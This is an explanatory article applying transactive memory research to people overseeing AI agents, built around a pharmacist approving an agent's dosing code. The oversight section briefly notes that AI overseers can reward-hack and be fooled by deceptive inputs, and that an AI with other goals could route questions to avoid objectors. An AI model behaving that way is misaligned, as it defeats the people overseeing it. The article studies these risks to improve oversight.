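# Dividing cognitive labor between humans and AI according to who knows what

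## What is transactive memory, and how does it apply to people overseeing AI?

A transactive memory system is a group's shared arrangement for storing and retrieving knowledge that different members hold, guided by their beliefs about who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and two colleagues proposed the idea in 1985 to explain how couples divide the work of remembering. Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, list air traffic controllers, anesthesia teams, software developers and top managers among the groups researchers have since studied. More recently, the idea has been applied to people who work with AI systems. It is especially relevant to overseers, the people responsible for judging, correcting or approving what an AI system produces or does.

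Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks of many steps by itself, has built a dosing calculator for a hospital's patients with weak kidneys, and a pharmacist has to approve it. The agent has produced a table of reduced doses for forty drugs, along with several hundred lines of code that fetch each patient's latest blood results and look up the dose. The pharmacist knows the drugs well enough to spot a bad dose in the table within seconds, but she can't read the code, where a mistake could hurt someone just as badly. For example, some laboratories report creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, in milligrams per deciliter and others in micromoles per liter. A result of 5 milligrams per deciliter, a sign of failing kidneys, equals about 440 micromoles per liter. If the code reads the 5 as micromoles per liter, it will treat the patient's kidneys as healthy and recommend full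 doses.

She signs for both halves of the work, so she has to decide what to check herself, what to take on trust and whom to ask. Wegner's theory is about how people who work together make these decisions, mostly without noticing.

### Remembering through other people

Wegner started from the memory of one person, which has to take in information (encoding), keep it (storage) and get it back when needed (retrieval). People also have some idea of what their memory contains, which psychologists call metamemory. Most people can tell at once that they know their own phone number and don't know their dentist's. Metamemory also covers information kept outside the head. Someone who owns a cookbook needn't remember a recipe, only that the book has it and which shelf the book is on. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske, Hermanns and Brachten, 2026), summarizing Wegner's work from 1985 and 1987,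 describes memory in such cases as recording a label and a location instead of the information itself.

Another person can take the place of the cookbook. Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, give the example of someone who doesn't know where the candles are but can still find them in a blackout by asking the partner who does. Each partner needs a directory, a record of what each of the others knows. The record can be very short. The pharmacist's directory doesn't need to contain any code, only the fact that a particular database engineer two floors down understands the laboratory feed.

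Encoding, storage and retrieval then happen between people as well as within them. Members learn who in the group has which expertise, keep that knowledge current, and go to the right person when they need something. Metaknowledge, or knowledge about knowledge, includes awareness of both what one knows oneself and what others know, and a person can be right about one but wrong about the other. The pharmacist may know that she can't read code but be quite wrong about how well the agent writes it.

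### The computer-network version

The 1991 paper already drew a comparison with computers. Some computers share memory by reading from and writing to one common store. People can't do that because their brains aren't connected, so they work like computers with separate memories, each of which keeps an abbreviated record of what the others contain. Wegner (1995), in *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory*, developed the comparison and named three processes that a group has to get right: directory updating, information allocation and retrieval coordination.

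Directory updating means learning who knows what in the group. On the first day, the pharmacist's entry for the agent might be "good at programming", which is true but too general to help her much. Suppose that over two months she sees its programs run without a fault, except that it twice misreads abbreviations used only at her hospital. She can then check its general coding lightly and look closely at anything specific to the hospital. The agent could also keep a record of her. Her corrections to doses have held up, but she has approved every piece of code without comment, which is weak evidence that the code was fine and somewhat stronger evidence that she didn't read it.

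Information allocation means assigning each item of information to a member of the group. In March the laboratory emails the pharmacist a notice that it will report creatinine in different units. The notice looks technical, so she leaves it to the technical side. The agent has no inbox and never receives it. Because no one is responsible for the notice, the calculator will go on using the old units.

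Retrieval coordination means using knowledge of who knows what to plan how to find information. Suppose the pharmacist wonders what the calculator does for a patient with no recent blood test. She can ask the agent or, better, have it set up a test run that she can watch. Whether the program should behave that way is a clinical question for her to answer, but she first needs someone to describe the behavior in words she understands. If the description comes from the same agent that wrote the code, she may want the database engineer to confirm it.

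Some errors can be caught only by combining both kinds of knowledge. Wegner calls such combinations integrations, which Lewis and Herndon explain as new knowledge that appears when members discover links between what each of them knows. The units error is a likely example, because neither of the facts needed to spot it is alarming alone. The pharmacist knows that laboratories use two units, and the agent can report that the code reads a bare number from a column without converting it.

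Dividing the work also creates gaps that would not arise between two strangers who each tried to remember everything. Wegner and colleagues imagine a couple in which one partner has always remembered the directions on trips, until the other suddenly starts doing it too. While they sort out the new arrangement, sometimes both will store the same item, and sometimes neither will because each leaves it to the other. In their experiment, an imposed division of topics helped pairs of strangers remember but hindered real couples. For an overseer, duplicated work is a nuisance, but a gap is more serious. She might assume that the agent's tests cover the units while the agent's instructions leave all clinical inputs to her, so neither checks the units.

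### Where directory entries come from

A wrong entry harms all three processes, so it matters how people get their entries. Wegner and colleagues describe four sources and say there are surely others.

The easiest way to judge what a partner knows is by stereotype. Before people know anything about a partner, they guess from sex, age and other social categories, and the 1991 paper calls these guesses default settings. An overseer also has defaults about AI systems, perhaps that they are good at code and unreliable on anything local. If a system has only her job title, pharmacist, it would have to use defaults about pharmacists. Those might not include programming, though plenty of pharmacists can program.

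Entries are firmer when people negotiate who is responsible for what. Once one partner agrees to do the bills, that partner becomes the couple's source for financial matters, though the expertise may come later or not at all. Similarly, if a hospital rules that the pharmacist "owns" the calculator, she immediately becomes the person to ask about its code, even if she never learns to read it.

People also compare a partner's expertise with their own. They may pick up clues from the tastes and past activities the partner mentions, since someone who likes the zoo may know about animals. Or they may reason from their own ignorance, which an overseer should be careful about, because almost anyone can seem more expert to a person who knows very little about a subject. The pharmacist is right to think that the agent writes better code than she does, but this particular code could still be wrong.

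The last source of beliefs about who knows what is access to information: who got it first, who spent longest with it, and who saw it most recently. A guest who has just talked to the host probably knows the current plan for the party. By this rule, people would nearly always assume the agent knows more than they do, since it has recently gone through all the relevant files. But access may be a poor sign of knowledge, because a system can open every file and still get the units wrong.

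*Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* proposes three measures of how good the resulting directories are. Accuracy is whether members' beliefs about each other's expertise are true, sharedness is whether they have the same picture of the system, and validation is how much they take part in it. An overseer who knows exactly what the agent is bad at but approves all its work without reading it scores high on accuracy and low on validation.

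### Specialization, credibility and coordination

Directories are hard to study outside a laboratory because they are in people's heads. Lewis (2003), in *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field*, built a 15-item questionnaire for this purpose and tested it on 124 laboratory teams, 64 consulting teams of MBA students and 27 teams from technology companies. Team members answer on a five-point scale. A reference page at UC San Diego gives the questionnaire's reliability as above 0.80, which means that answers to items on the same theme agree well.

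*When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) defines the three themes that the items cover. Specialization means that partners have different expertise, with little overlap. Credibility is each partner's confidence that the other's contributions are reliable. Coordination is the ability to use their combined knowledge smoothly, without much prompting or repeated effort.

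Specialization, credibility and coordination are signs that a transactive memory system exists. Lewis and Herndon warn against treating them as the system's parts, which are an organized store of knowledge and the processes that work on it. The three count as signs only when they appear together, since a team can also coordinate well because it follows a strict schedule or a chain of command. Even together, they don't show whether the pharmacist is right to trust the agent. If she approves whatever it sends her, the work flows smoothly, she reports that she trusts its knowledge, and the two have different expertise, so all three signs are present even though nobody has checked the code. Credibility measures only how much she trusts the agent, so whether it has earned that trust has to be measured separately.

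A transactive memory system also differs from a shared mental model, another idea from the psychology of teams, in which members hold the same knowledge of, for example, the task or the plan. Two pharmacists who both know the dosing protocol by heart have a shared mental model of it. The second can double-check the table of doses, but neither can check the code. A transactive memory system needs some common knowledge too, chiefly about who knows what, but much of its value comes from the knowledge members don't share. Lewis and Herndon therefore object to the popular definition of it as "a shared understanding of who knows what", which leaves out both the members' differing expertise and the processes that keep changing the directory as the group works.

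### Oversight as a problem of allocation

Having another AI system approve the half of the work that the pharmacist can't follow carries its own risks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) defines oversight as the monitoring, guidance and control of AI systems, and gives some reasons for not leaving it to AI alone. AI overseers may have the same blind spots as the systems they watch, and deceptive inputs may fool them. They are also prone to reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was for. The paper also describes problems with relying on unaided people, who are hard to supply in sufficient numbers and whom AI often outperforms.

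Automated oversight methods also depend on human judgment. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, developers train a model on people's ratings of its outputs, so the model learns from hurried raters' errors to produce work that looks good whether or not it is. Meanwhile, outputs get longer and more complex with every generation of models. More people are also overseeing AI as part of their jobs. Akgun and Toker describe knowledge workers moving from carrying out tasks to verifying and editing AI output.

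Amplified oversight is the attempt to use AI to help people oversee AI, including systems that surpass them in some fields. Many researchers call it scalable oversight, but Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer "amplified" because "scalable" can also mean reviewing a very large number of outputs, a different problem. Proposed methods include AI critics, which point out flaws in an output, and debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. These methods aim to make the person a better judge, while transactive memory theory draws attention to the earlier step of deciding who should judge what.

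The pharmacist is the better judge of doses, and the agent is probably the better judge of code. If she decides everything, she will sometimes reject good code and will probably approve a good deal of bad code, but if the agent decides everything, nobody is overseeing it. The goal is complementarity, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, and this depends on their making different mistakes. Across eight sets of safety-related questions, Shi and colleagues found that small panels of human raters were about as accurate as the AI model, and that many of the errors fell on different questions. Somebody still has to know which of the two to believe in each case. This is hard for an overseer in a field she doesn't know, because she can't tell a sound answer from a plausible one. She has to rely on outward signs, such as the system's past record or the confidence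 it states.

Lewis and Herndon expect transactive memory to help more when members share a goal than when their goals conflict, since a member with other motives can use knowledge of who knows what to avoid asking the person who would object. An overseer can't assume that an AI system shares her goals, as she usually could with a colleague, because finding out whether the system is doing what people want is part of her job. If the system has a good record of what she can't check, that record also shows which mistakes she would miss.

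### Calibration and over-reliance

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated system gives answers with 80 percent confidence, about 80 in every 100 of them are correct. The same test works on people, and it measures metaknowledge about oneself.

To be useful for dividing up work, an AI's confidence must be well calibrated and also higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A system that is right seven times in ten and states 70 percent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the pharmacist find the three wrong answers. Shi and colleagues found that better calibration in real models did not necessarily help identify more errors.

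Over-reliance is following an AI system when it is wrong and one would have done better alone. The pharmacist over-relies if the agent talks her out of a correct dose. She doesn't over-rely in this sense if she accepts faulty code that she could never have judged, although the work was badly allocated because nobody competent checked the code. Under-reliance is turning down help that would have made her right.

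Jain and colleagues adopt the idea from earlier research that appropriate reliance means matching trust to what the system can actually do, which is close to having an accurate directory entry for it. In their fact-checking experiments, showing people the AI assistant's verdicts, explanations and confidence led to over-reliance, while showing only the search results and evidence it had gathered led to more appropriate trust. If the same is true in the hospital, a page showing the calculator's recommendations for three sample patients, with the units written out, may help the pharmacist more than a note that the agent is 95 percent sure of its code.

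## Does knowing who knows what make human teams perform better?

Teams with stronger transactive memory systems tend to perform better, but the link is modest on average, and most of the studies can't show that the memory system caused the better performance. Experiments are better at showing causes, and in the main ones people memorized trivia, built radios and ranked new products by profit. The results suggest that knowing who knows what helps with some kinds of work and makes little difference to others.

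### Couples who already had a system

For their 1991 experiment, Wegner and colleagues recruited 59 dating couples at Trinity University in San Antonio. Some people worked with their own partner, and others with a stranger of the opposite sex from another couple. Each pair had about eight minutes to study 64 sentences and remember an underlined word or phrase in each. The sentences covered science, food, spelling, alcohol, history, television and psychology. A typical one stated that Midori is a Japanese melon liqueur. The pairs weren't allowed to talk while they studied.

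Some pairs got no further instructions. In the others, the experimenters named one partner the expert in certain areas and the other the expert in the rest, and asked each to remember the items in their own areas. Everyone expected a joint test, but after the pairs had spent five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, the experimenters separated the partners, and each wrote down whatever they could remember. An item counted for the pair if either partner recalled it.

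| Average items recalled, out of 64 | No areas assigned | Areas assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Real couples | 31.40 | 23.75 |
| Pairs of strangers | 27.64 | 30.14 |

The real couples remembered about four more items than the strangers without an assignment, but about six fewer with one. Wegner and colleagues concluded that the couples already had their own division of labor and that the assigned one interfered with it. A separate questionnaire supports the idea that couples had an existing division. When partners independently judged which of them knew more about each of seven areas, they agreed on 5.52 areas on average. Strangers who compared themselves with a typical person of the opposite sex agreed on 4.04, and chance would give 3.5.

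The couples did worst on items that the experimenters had assigned to them and that they already considered their own area, recalling 17 percent of these, against 28 percent for strangers. So they weren't simply falling back on old habits. Someone who knew more psychology than her partner forgot psychology items after hearing that psychology was her job. Wegner and colleagues compare this to a tennis stroke that falters when the player analyzes it. They hadn't predicted the result, though, and only 21 pairs supplied complete data for it, so it is tentative.

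The experiment gives stronger evidence for the damage from the imposed division than for the advantage of the real couples, which is the result that suggests transactive memory is useful. That advantage only just passed a one-tailed test (t = 1.69), which counts only differences in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about .10, above the usual .05 threshold. Wegner and colleagues themselves say this result is not particularly robust. Their paper also gives a different pair of averages for the strangers, 25.43 and 30.78, though the accompanying statistics fit the figures in the table better.

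People were also tested alone, so nobody could ask a partner for a forgotten item. The experiment is therefore about how couples divide up learning, and it provides little evidence about how they retrieve things from each other, which is much of what transactive memory is supposed to do. The results do make it less likely that the assignment had just annoyed or distracted the real couples, because then they should have done worse on the jigsaw puzzle too, and they didn't.

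Managers who impose a division of labor on a team can damage one that already works. An imposed division may not help a new team much either. The strangers gained only two or three items from their assignments, a difference that could easily be chance, and Wegner and colleagues suspect that people need practice before an assigned division helps.

### Groups that trained together

In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught volunteers to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and others alone. A week later, everyone had to recall the procedure and build a radio in a group of three. Those who had trained in a group stayed in it, while those who had trained alone joined new groups. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

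To find out why, Liang and colleagues had judges watch videotapes of the groups at work. The judges looked for people remembering different parts of the assembly, working together smoothly and trusting what the others said about radios. The researchers concluded that training together had helped mainly by building a transactive memory system. Lewis later based a questionnaire on the same three signs, calling them specialization, coordination and credibility.

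Groups that train together might also do better because their members get to know and perhaps like each other, and get general practice at working in a group. Liang and colleagues compared social factors with cognitive ones on the tapes, but they observed these factors rather than controlling them. A group that is building a good radio will probably look well coordinated and trusting, whatever the reason for its success.

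Later experiments have looked at some of these alternatives. In *The effects of team-skills training on transactive memory and performance*, Prichard and Ashleigh (2007) trained teams in general skills such as problem-solving, getting along, setting goals and allocating roles. These teams scored higher than untrained ones on team skill, transactive memory and performance. So a team can apparently develop a transactive memory system through general training as well as by practicing a particular task together. But because all three scores rose together, it's hard to tell how much of the better performance came from transactive memory. The training also overlapped with transactive memory, since learning to allocate roles is partly learning who should know what.

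Lewis and Herndon describe a 2007 experiment in which Kyle Lewis and three colleagues let groups develop a transactive memory system and then replaced one member. The groups kept using the old system and did worse on an assembly task. But when the experimenters coached such groups to stop and reflect on what the members now knew, they outperformed even groups whose membership hadn't changed. Outdated beliefs about who knows what would produce this pattern, while friendlier relations or better general teamwork wouldn't obviously do so.

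### How large the link is

Meta-analyses estimate the typical size of an effect by combining many studies. Some pool transactive memory with shared mental models, where members hold the same knowledge, under the name "team cognition". Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, found a correlation of .35 between team cognition and performance across 107 studies of 7,778 teams. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of knowing who knows what, since a team can score high on team cognition because its members all know the same things.

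*The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) used a nearly identical set of studies, but separated team cognition in which members' knowledge matches from team cognition in which it is complementary, as in a transactive memory system. The correlation with performance was .29 for complementary knowledge, based on 62 correlations and 3,766 teams, and .39 for matching knowledge. A 2010 meta-analysis found the reverse order, so it isn't settled which kind is more strongly correlated with performance.

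A correlation of .29 means that differences in transactive memory go along with about 8 percent of the variation in performance. If both follow a bell curve, a team in the top half for transactive memory has about a 59 percent chance of being in the top half for performance, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. This is a useful edge, but about 41 percent of those teams would still be in the bottom half for performance.

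Even the .29 is adjusted upward from a raw average of .25, because Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues corrected for measurement error. Random noise in two measures lowers the measured correlation between them, so the standard correction divides the raw correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, about .86 here. This corrects for noise but not for bias, which could arise if happy teams rate everything about themselves highly.

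The correlation also varies widely around the average. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues estimate that the true correlation runs from .07 to .51 across the middle 80 percent of settings, so transactive memory hardly matters in some kinds of team. *Transactive memory systems in context* (Bachrach, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) used 76 studies and traced part of the variation to national culture. The link between transactive memory and performance was stronger in countries where people accept large differences in power and where loyalty to one's own group is strong.

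The kind of task probably matters as well. Lewis and Herndon expect transactive memory to help most when people can split the work into parts that need different skills and when someone can show that an answer is right. They expect it to help less when the outcome is a matter of taste, since diverse experts may disagree. These are propositions for others to test, though they note that the link between transactive memory and performance has been strong in assembly tasks and weak in some others.

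Bachrach and colleagues also found that teams with more diverse information tended to have weaker transactive memory systems. Such teams presumably have the most to gain from knowing who knows what, but people from different fields may find it hard to judge each other's expertise, just as the pharmacist finds it hard to judge the agent's expertise from its code.

### What questionnaires leave out

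Many of the studies in these averages did not measure anyone's directory of who knows what. They used Lewis's questionnaire, which records what members believe about their team. If everyone calls Paul the marketing expert, a high score is much weaker evidence that he knows anything about marketing than that his teammates believe he does.

Good performance may also cause a high transactive memory score. After a good quarter, team members may look back and decide that they are credible and well coordinated. The problem is worse in studies that also have members rate their team's performance, because a cheerful team can give high ratings on both measures.

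Other factors could also cause both stronger transactive memory and better performance. Bachrach and colleagues found stronger transactive memory in teams with effective leaders and more able members. A good leader could improve a team's results in many ways unrelated to whether members know who knows what. Researchers can adjust for the causes they have measured, but correlational studies of ordinary workplaces will always leave some causes unmeasured.

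The meta-analysis *Empirical perspectives of transactive memory systems* (2020) found that the way researchers measured transactive memory made no difference to its link with team outcomes, and that there was too little evidence to say that laboratory and field studies differed. The similar results across measures offer some reassurance that questionnaires don't greatly inflate the link, because if they did, we would expect them to give different results from direct tests. But agreement between methods doesn't show what causes the correlation.

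A better measure would check the directory itself, and could use the three standards from *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* (Brandon and Hollingshead, 2004): accuracy, sharedness and validation (taking part). Brandon and Hollingshead call a system that does well on all three "convergent" and consider it ideal.

A team's beliefs about who knows what can easily be shared but wrong, or accurate but held by only one member. If the pharmacist and the database engineer both wrongly believe that the agent converts laboratory units, they share an inaccurate directory entry. If only the engineer knows about the units, the entry is accurate but the pharmacist can't use it.

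Brandon and Hollingshead also say that a good entry should contain a task, the expertise it requires and the person who has it. The pharmacist's first entry for the agent, "good at programming", leaves out the task. A more useful entry is "The agent can write the lookup code, but the engineer should check how it reads the laboratory feed", because she can see from it what to do next.

Their paper is a theoretical model, so it can't show that teams with convergent systems perform better. The closest thing to a test is *Transactive memory in organizational groups* (2003), which measured how much knowledge established work groups had, how specialized it was, how far members agreed on who knew what, and whether they were right. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues report that in these groups, at a large clothing and sporting goods company, stronger transactive memory went with better performance. That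 is better evidence than a questionnaire about trust, but it can't rule out that performing well leads group members to learn more about each other.

### One well-informed member or several

Convergence would take a lot of effort in a large or changing team, because everyone would have to keep track of what everyone else knows. In *The Catalyst Effect*, Mell, van Knippenberg and van Ginkel (2014) asked whether it is enough for one person to know who knows what. They use "metaknowledge" to mean knowledge of what other people know, excluding knowledge about oneself.

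In their experiment, 112 teams of three students played consultants and ranked five product ideas by profit for each of two clients. One of the products was Acqua di Roma, a flavored mineral water. The finance department expected to sell 50 million bottles at a profit of 1.50 euros each, or 75 million euros, and market research suggested that sales could be 25 percent higher. But the production department could get only 100,000 liters of syrup, and according to the research department, 10 million bottles needed 25,000 liters. So the company could make only 40 million bottles and couldn't meet the extra demand. Those bottles would earn 60 million euros, or 55 million after a legal bill of 5 million.

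In half the teams, one person had all the facts about Acqua di Roma and could do this calculation alone. In the other teams, the facts were split by department, so a student with the market research might argue for the drink without knowing about the syrup. Mell and colleagues call the first arrangement connected and the second disconnected.

They also gave each team five pieces of metaknowledge, such as which member had extra information from market research. In some teams one member received all five, while in the others each member received one or two. Every team therefore had the same amount of metaknowledge, and only its distribution differed.

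Scores could range from 0 to 24, and a team that ranked the products at random would average 8. Teams with connected facts averaged 12.85. Teams with disconnected facts averaged 9.81, not much better than guessing, so having the relevant facts among a team's members clearly wasn't enough.

Concentrating the metaknowledge made no difference overall, but it seemed to help the teams with disconnected facts. For teams with connected facts, the difference went the other way and was small enough to be chance. The advantage in the disconnected teams was slight, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation in scores. Like the couples' advantage in 1991, it was significant in a one-tailed test but would not have been in a two-tailed one (p of about .08). The evidence that the effect of concentration depended on how the facts were split was somewhat stronger (p < .05).

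In the recordings, people in disconnected teams with one well-informed member asked more questions aimed at a particular kind of knowledge, such as "Are there any legal issues with this?" Teams that asked more of these questions discussed and combined more facts, and teams that combined more facts ranked the products better. Mell and colleagues think the central member helps by setting an example. Once one person asks openly for missing information, the others feel freer to do the same, and they learn from the question who is likely to have the answer.

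This doesn't prove that teams perform better when they know who knows what than when they don't, because every team had some metaknowledge. That metaknowledge was also accurate, because the experimenters supplied it, whereas real teams can be wrong about who knows what. If one person holds all the metaknowledge and some of it is wrong, the mistake may go unnoticed. Mell and colleagues add that their teams had a common goal, and that a central member with other motives could hoard metaknowledge or use it to manipulate people.

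### Predictions for an overseer and an AI system

None of these studies included an AI system, so applying their findings to one is an inference. The correlation of .29 comes from groups of people who could all learn about each other, so it would be a poor estimate of how much the pharmacist gains from a better directory of what the agent knows.

The experiment by Mell and colleagues gives the most specific prediction, which is that a good directory should matter most when neither partner can see a problem alone. For example, the pharmacist and the agent each hold only one of the facts needed to spot the units error, so a partner who knows what the other has can ask the right question. Knowing more about the agent's abilities should make much less difference for the table of doses, because the pharmacist already has all the facts she needs.

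The same experiment suggests that only one partner may need a good directory, as long as that partner asks questions. An agent with a fair record of what the pharmacist knows could ask her which units the laboratory uses before it writes any code, which would take little effort. But if only the agent knows who knows what, it also decides which questions reach her, and it may not share her goals. I expect oversight would be safer if she had her own directory, even a rough one, though this would give up some of the effort saved by having only one partner keep a directory.

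The couples experiment suggests caution when reassigning responsibilities. Suppose the pharmacist has learned over several months to check anything specific to her hospital, whether clinical or technical. If the hospital then makes her responsible for "clinical content" and the agent for "technical content", she may stop checking the abbreviations she used to catch. The agent might follow the new rule immediately, so most of the confusion would be hers. The hospital could reduce the risk by finding out what she already checks before it writes the policy.

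The radio experiment is a reason to let overseers practice with the system they will oversee, on tasks with known answers. The pharmacist could review a few old calculators with the agent, including some with known faults, and see which faults she catches and which the agent catches. A general course on AI would teach her less about this agent. Practice would also test her directory directly, unlike a questionnaire about how much she trusts the agent.

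## Can an AI system share a transactive memory with people?

People can learn what an AI system is good for and consult it accordingly. There is much less evidence that an AI system can learn what its human partners know and keep that knowledge current. Rubin (2025), in *Teamwork makes the dream work*, doesn't consider it evident that people and AI could develop a transactive memory system together.

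The answer affects how much an overseer has to do herself. If the agent has no directory entry for the pharmacist, the overseer has to think of every question the two need to ask each other.

### A health coach as a teammate

Hopf, Nahr and colleagues (2025) argue in *The group mind of hybrid teams with humans and intelligent agents* that an AI system can be a full member of a transactive memory system. They studied two coaches built on MobileCoach, a software platform for health programs. MAX, a chatbot, taught asthma patients aged 10 to 15 about the disease, sent them reminders, and brought in a relative or a health professional when a task needed one. PEACH helped people who wanted to change a personality trait, for example to become more outgoing.

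Hopf and colleagues' argument depends on the difference between a store where people look things up, like a cookbook, and a member whose knowledge and abilities they rely on. They propose that people treat an AI system as a store when it can't handle the whole activity, and as a member when it does the work at least as well as a person and the task is complex and demands a lot of knowledge. For example, an AI coach that records a patient's goals and shows them again later is still a store, however reliable it is.

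MAX's role varied by task. It couldn't judge whether a child was using an inhaler properly, so it only stored the videos and the checklist, and asthma experts rated the videos. But it handled nearly all the conversation by itself. Of 15,152 conversational turns, 15,078 were between patients and MAX, and the other 74 were between patients and health professionals. MAX also kept a record of which relative was supervising each child, and texted that relative when a task needed two people, such as filming the child inhaling.

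MAX was therefore passing jobs to people who could do them, which is part of what a transactive memory system does, but its designers seem to have written most of its directory. MAX texted a child's mother because its records listed her as the supervising relative, and the videos went to professionals because the program required it. Nothing in the case suggests MAX could have discovered that one nurse judged inhaler technique better than another. In Wegner's terms, it could allocate information and coordinate retrieval, but it did little directory updating.

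Hopf and colleagues labeled 120 passages in their study material as evidence of transactive memory and only 2 as evidence of metamemory, the knowledge of what one knows and where to find the rest. They leave open whether an AI system can have metamemory. The platform's researchers worked on models that used phone data to predict when a user would respond to a message, but those models tracked when people were available, not what they knew.

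There are also reasons to doubt that MAX and PEACH did their jobs as well as a person. The 99.5 percent figure measures how much of the conversation MAX handled, not how well. People wrote PEACH's dialogue in advance, and users sometimes had to pick from a few set replies, which one of them described as "cramped small talk". About two-thirds of the interview text, by word count, comes from researchers, whom Hopf and colleagues reached through the team that developed and studied the coaches. These researchers supplied much of the description of MAX as a social actor. Patients and doctors liked the coaches too, but people can like a chatbot without relying on it as they would on an expert.

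If Hopf and colleagues are right about when people accept an AI system as a member, this creates a problem for oversight. People can act only on how capable they think the system is. Nobody on the care teams needed to inspect the models that MobileCoach had learned from data, and one researcher compared this to not noticing the calculations one's own eyes make. People normally treat trusted colleagues this way, but the more competent the agent seems, the more the pharmacist may feel that its code is not her concern, even though checking it is her job.

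### Assistants that forget the user

Meske and colleagues reached a more skeptical conclusion after interviewing 14 knowledge workers who regularly used general AI assistants, 11 of them daily or almost daily. The workers had learned what the assistants were good at, but the assistants had no lasting record of the workers' own strengths. An assistant could pick up some of a person's background within one chat but lost it by the next, which one interviewee described as "always like a restart".

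Meske and colleagues describe this as memory that lasts only as long as the conversation. They argue that an assistant without a lasting directory can't identify whom to approach, which would help explain why the interviewees found it passive. It responded to what they typed but rarely disagreed or asked them questions, whereas a colleague who knew they had the relevant expertise might come to them unprompted. Documents also went only from the person to the assistant.

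The paper doesn't say when the interviews took place, but its newest references are from 2025, and the finding about memory already looks dated. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) describes AI memory systems that automatically record people's decisions and reasons as they work and retrieve them later, so a new chat needn't start from scratch. The complaint about passivity also fits a chat assistant better than an agent that works through a long task and can stop to ask a question.

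Even an agent that remembers someone's past work may not know what that person knows. Since the pharmacist approves code without comment, the agent couldn't learn from a perfect record of her approvals whether she understood any of it. It would have to estimate her understanding and act on the estimate, perhaps by suggesting that the database engineer review the next program. The interviews can't show whether assistants with lasting memory do this. Meske and colleagues recommend building a directory of who knows what into AI systems, studying its effects, and then following people who use them over time. For now, their finding is good evidence about assistants that forget their users but only weak evidence about the limits of AI systems in general.

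Hopf et al. and Meske et al. disagree less than it seems. MAX's designers gave everyone a role, while the general assistants had no one to tell them about the rest of the team. The two papers also set different standards for membership. Hopf et al. need only that people rely on the system's knowledge and that the system stores and retrieves some information itself, while Meske et al. expect each side to know what the other knows.

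The stricter standard is more useful for oversight because in a one-way system the person has to do all the asking. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* warns that information an AI system holds may never come up if clinicians don't know to ask for it. The pharmacist, for example, would ask about the units only if they already suspected a problem with them.

### Intensive-care teams and a ventilator

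People might benefit from including an AI system in their directory of who knows what, even if the system has no directory of its own. For *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) filmed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses, in 45 teams of four, treating a simulated patient with a life-threatening condition. The AI system was a ventilator that continuously adjusted itself to data from the patient.

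An observer who didn't know the hypotheses watched the recordings and labeled 9,850 actions. Searching the ventilator's screens for particular data counted as consulting the AI, and asking a teammate whether the patient's heart had already been slow on arrival counted as consulting a colleague. The observer also labeled the use of ordinary equipment, new ideas about the diagnosis, and speaking up (voicing a doubt or contradicting what others were saying or doing).

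Two doctors scored each team's diagnosis and treatment against a checklist, and the researchers split the teams at the median score. They then looked at which action came directly after each consultation. The z-values in the table show whether an action followed more often (positive) or less often (negative) than expected by chance. Values beyond 1.96 in either direction are statistically significant.

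| What came next | After consulting the ventilator, higher-performing teams | After consulting the ventilator, lower-performing teams | After consulting a colleague, higher-performing teams | After consulting a colleague, lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Speaking up | 5.09 | 0.87 | −2.06 | −1.92 |

In the higher-performing teams, people tended to propose a diagnosis or voice a doubt right after someone had consulted the ventilator. The lower-performing teams showed no such reliable pattern, although they consulted the ventilator about as often (19.1 times per 20 minutes, against 16.5 in the higher-performing teams). The higher-performing teams may therefore have made more use of the information they got from it. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that contradicting a colleague feels safer when the evidence comes from a machine,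 because the speaker risks less personal blame.

But nobody assigned teams to consult the ventilator or ignore it, so the results don't show that consulting it caused anything. A doctor who already suspects a collapsed lung may check the ventilator to confirm it before announcing the diagnosis. Good doctors may do this more often, and their teams would score higher with or without the ventilator. Bienefeld and colleagues acknowledge that the design limits causal conclusions, and that teams could reach the right diagnosis without the AI's information.

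The difference between better and worse teams is also less certain than the table suggests, because a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant result in the other may still be close together. A rough test is to divide the gap between the two z-values by the square root of two. This gives about 3.0 for speaking up, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and about 1.0 for new hypotheses, which could easily be.

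The negative values for consulting colleagues are not a good reason to avoid asking a colleague. People often ask a colleague several questions in a row, so the next labeled action may have been another question. The comparison was also uneven, because the staff had used the ventilator for almost three years on average but had never worked in the same team. They may have known more about the information they could get from the ventilator than about what they could learn from their teammates.

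The ventilator had no record of who in the room knew what, and it couldn't start a conversation. The study therefore suggests that people can usefully include an AI system in their directories of who knows what, but not that the system can keep such a directory itself.

### Asking the AI before a colleague

Once people's directories include an AI system, they may consult it instead of each other, and could lose track of what their colleagues know. When the pharmacist asks the database engineer about the laboratory feed, she gets an answer and also learns how well the engineer knows the feed. The engineer learns that a dosing calculator depends on it, and might warn her the next time the feed changes. If she asks the agent instead, she may get the same answer, but she and the engineer learn nothing about each other.

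People seem to ask AI first. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), software developers typically agreed that they turned to AI for feedback sooner than to teammates. Yet before the study period they typically disagreed that AI was more helpful than teammates for solving a current problem, and in questionnaires at the end of their working days they were undecided. The paper concludes that the hurdle to asking is lower with AI than with teammates.

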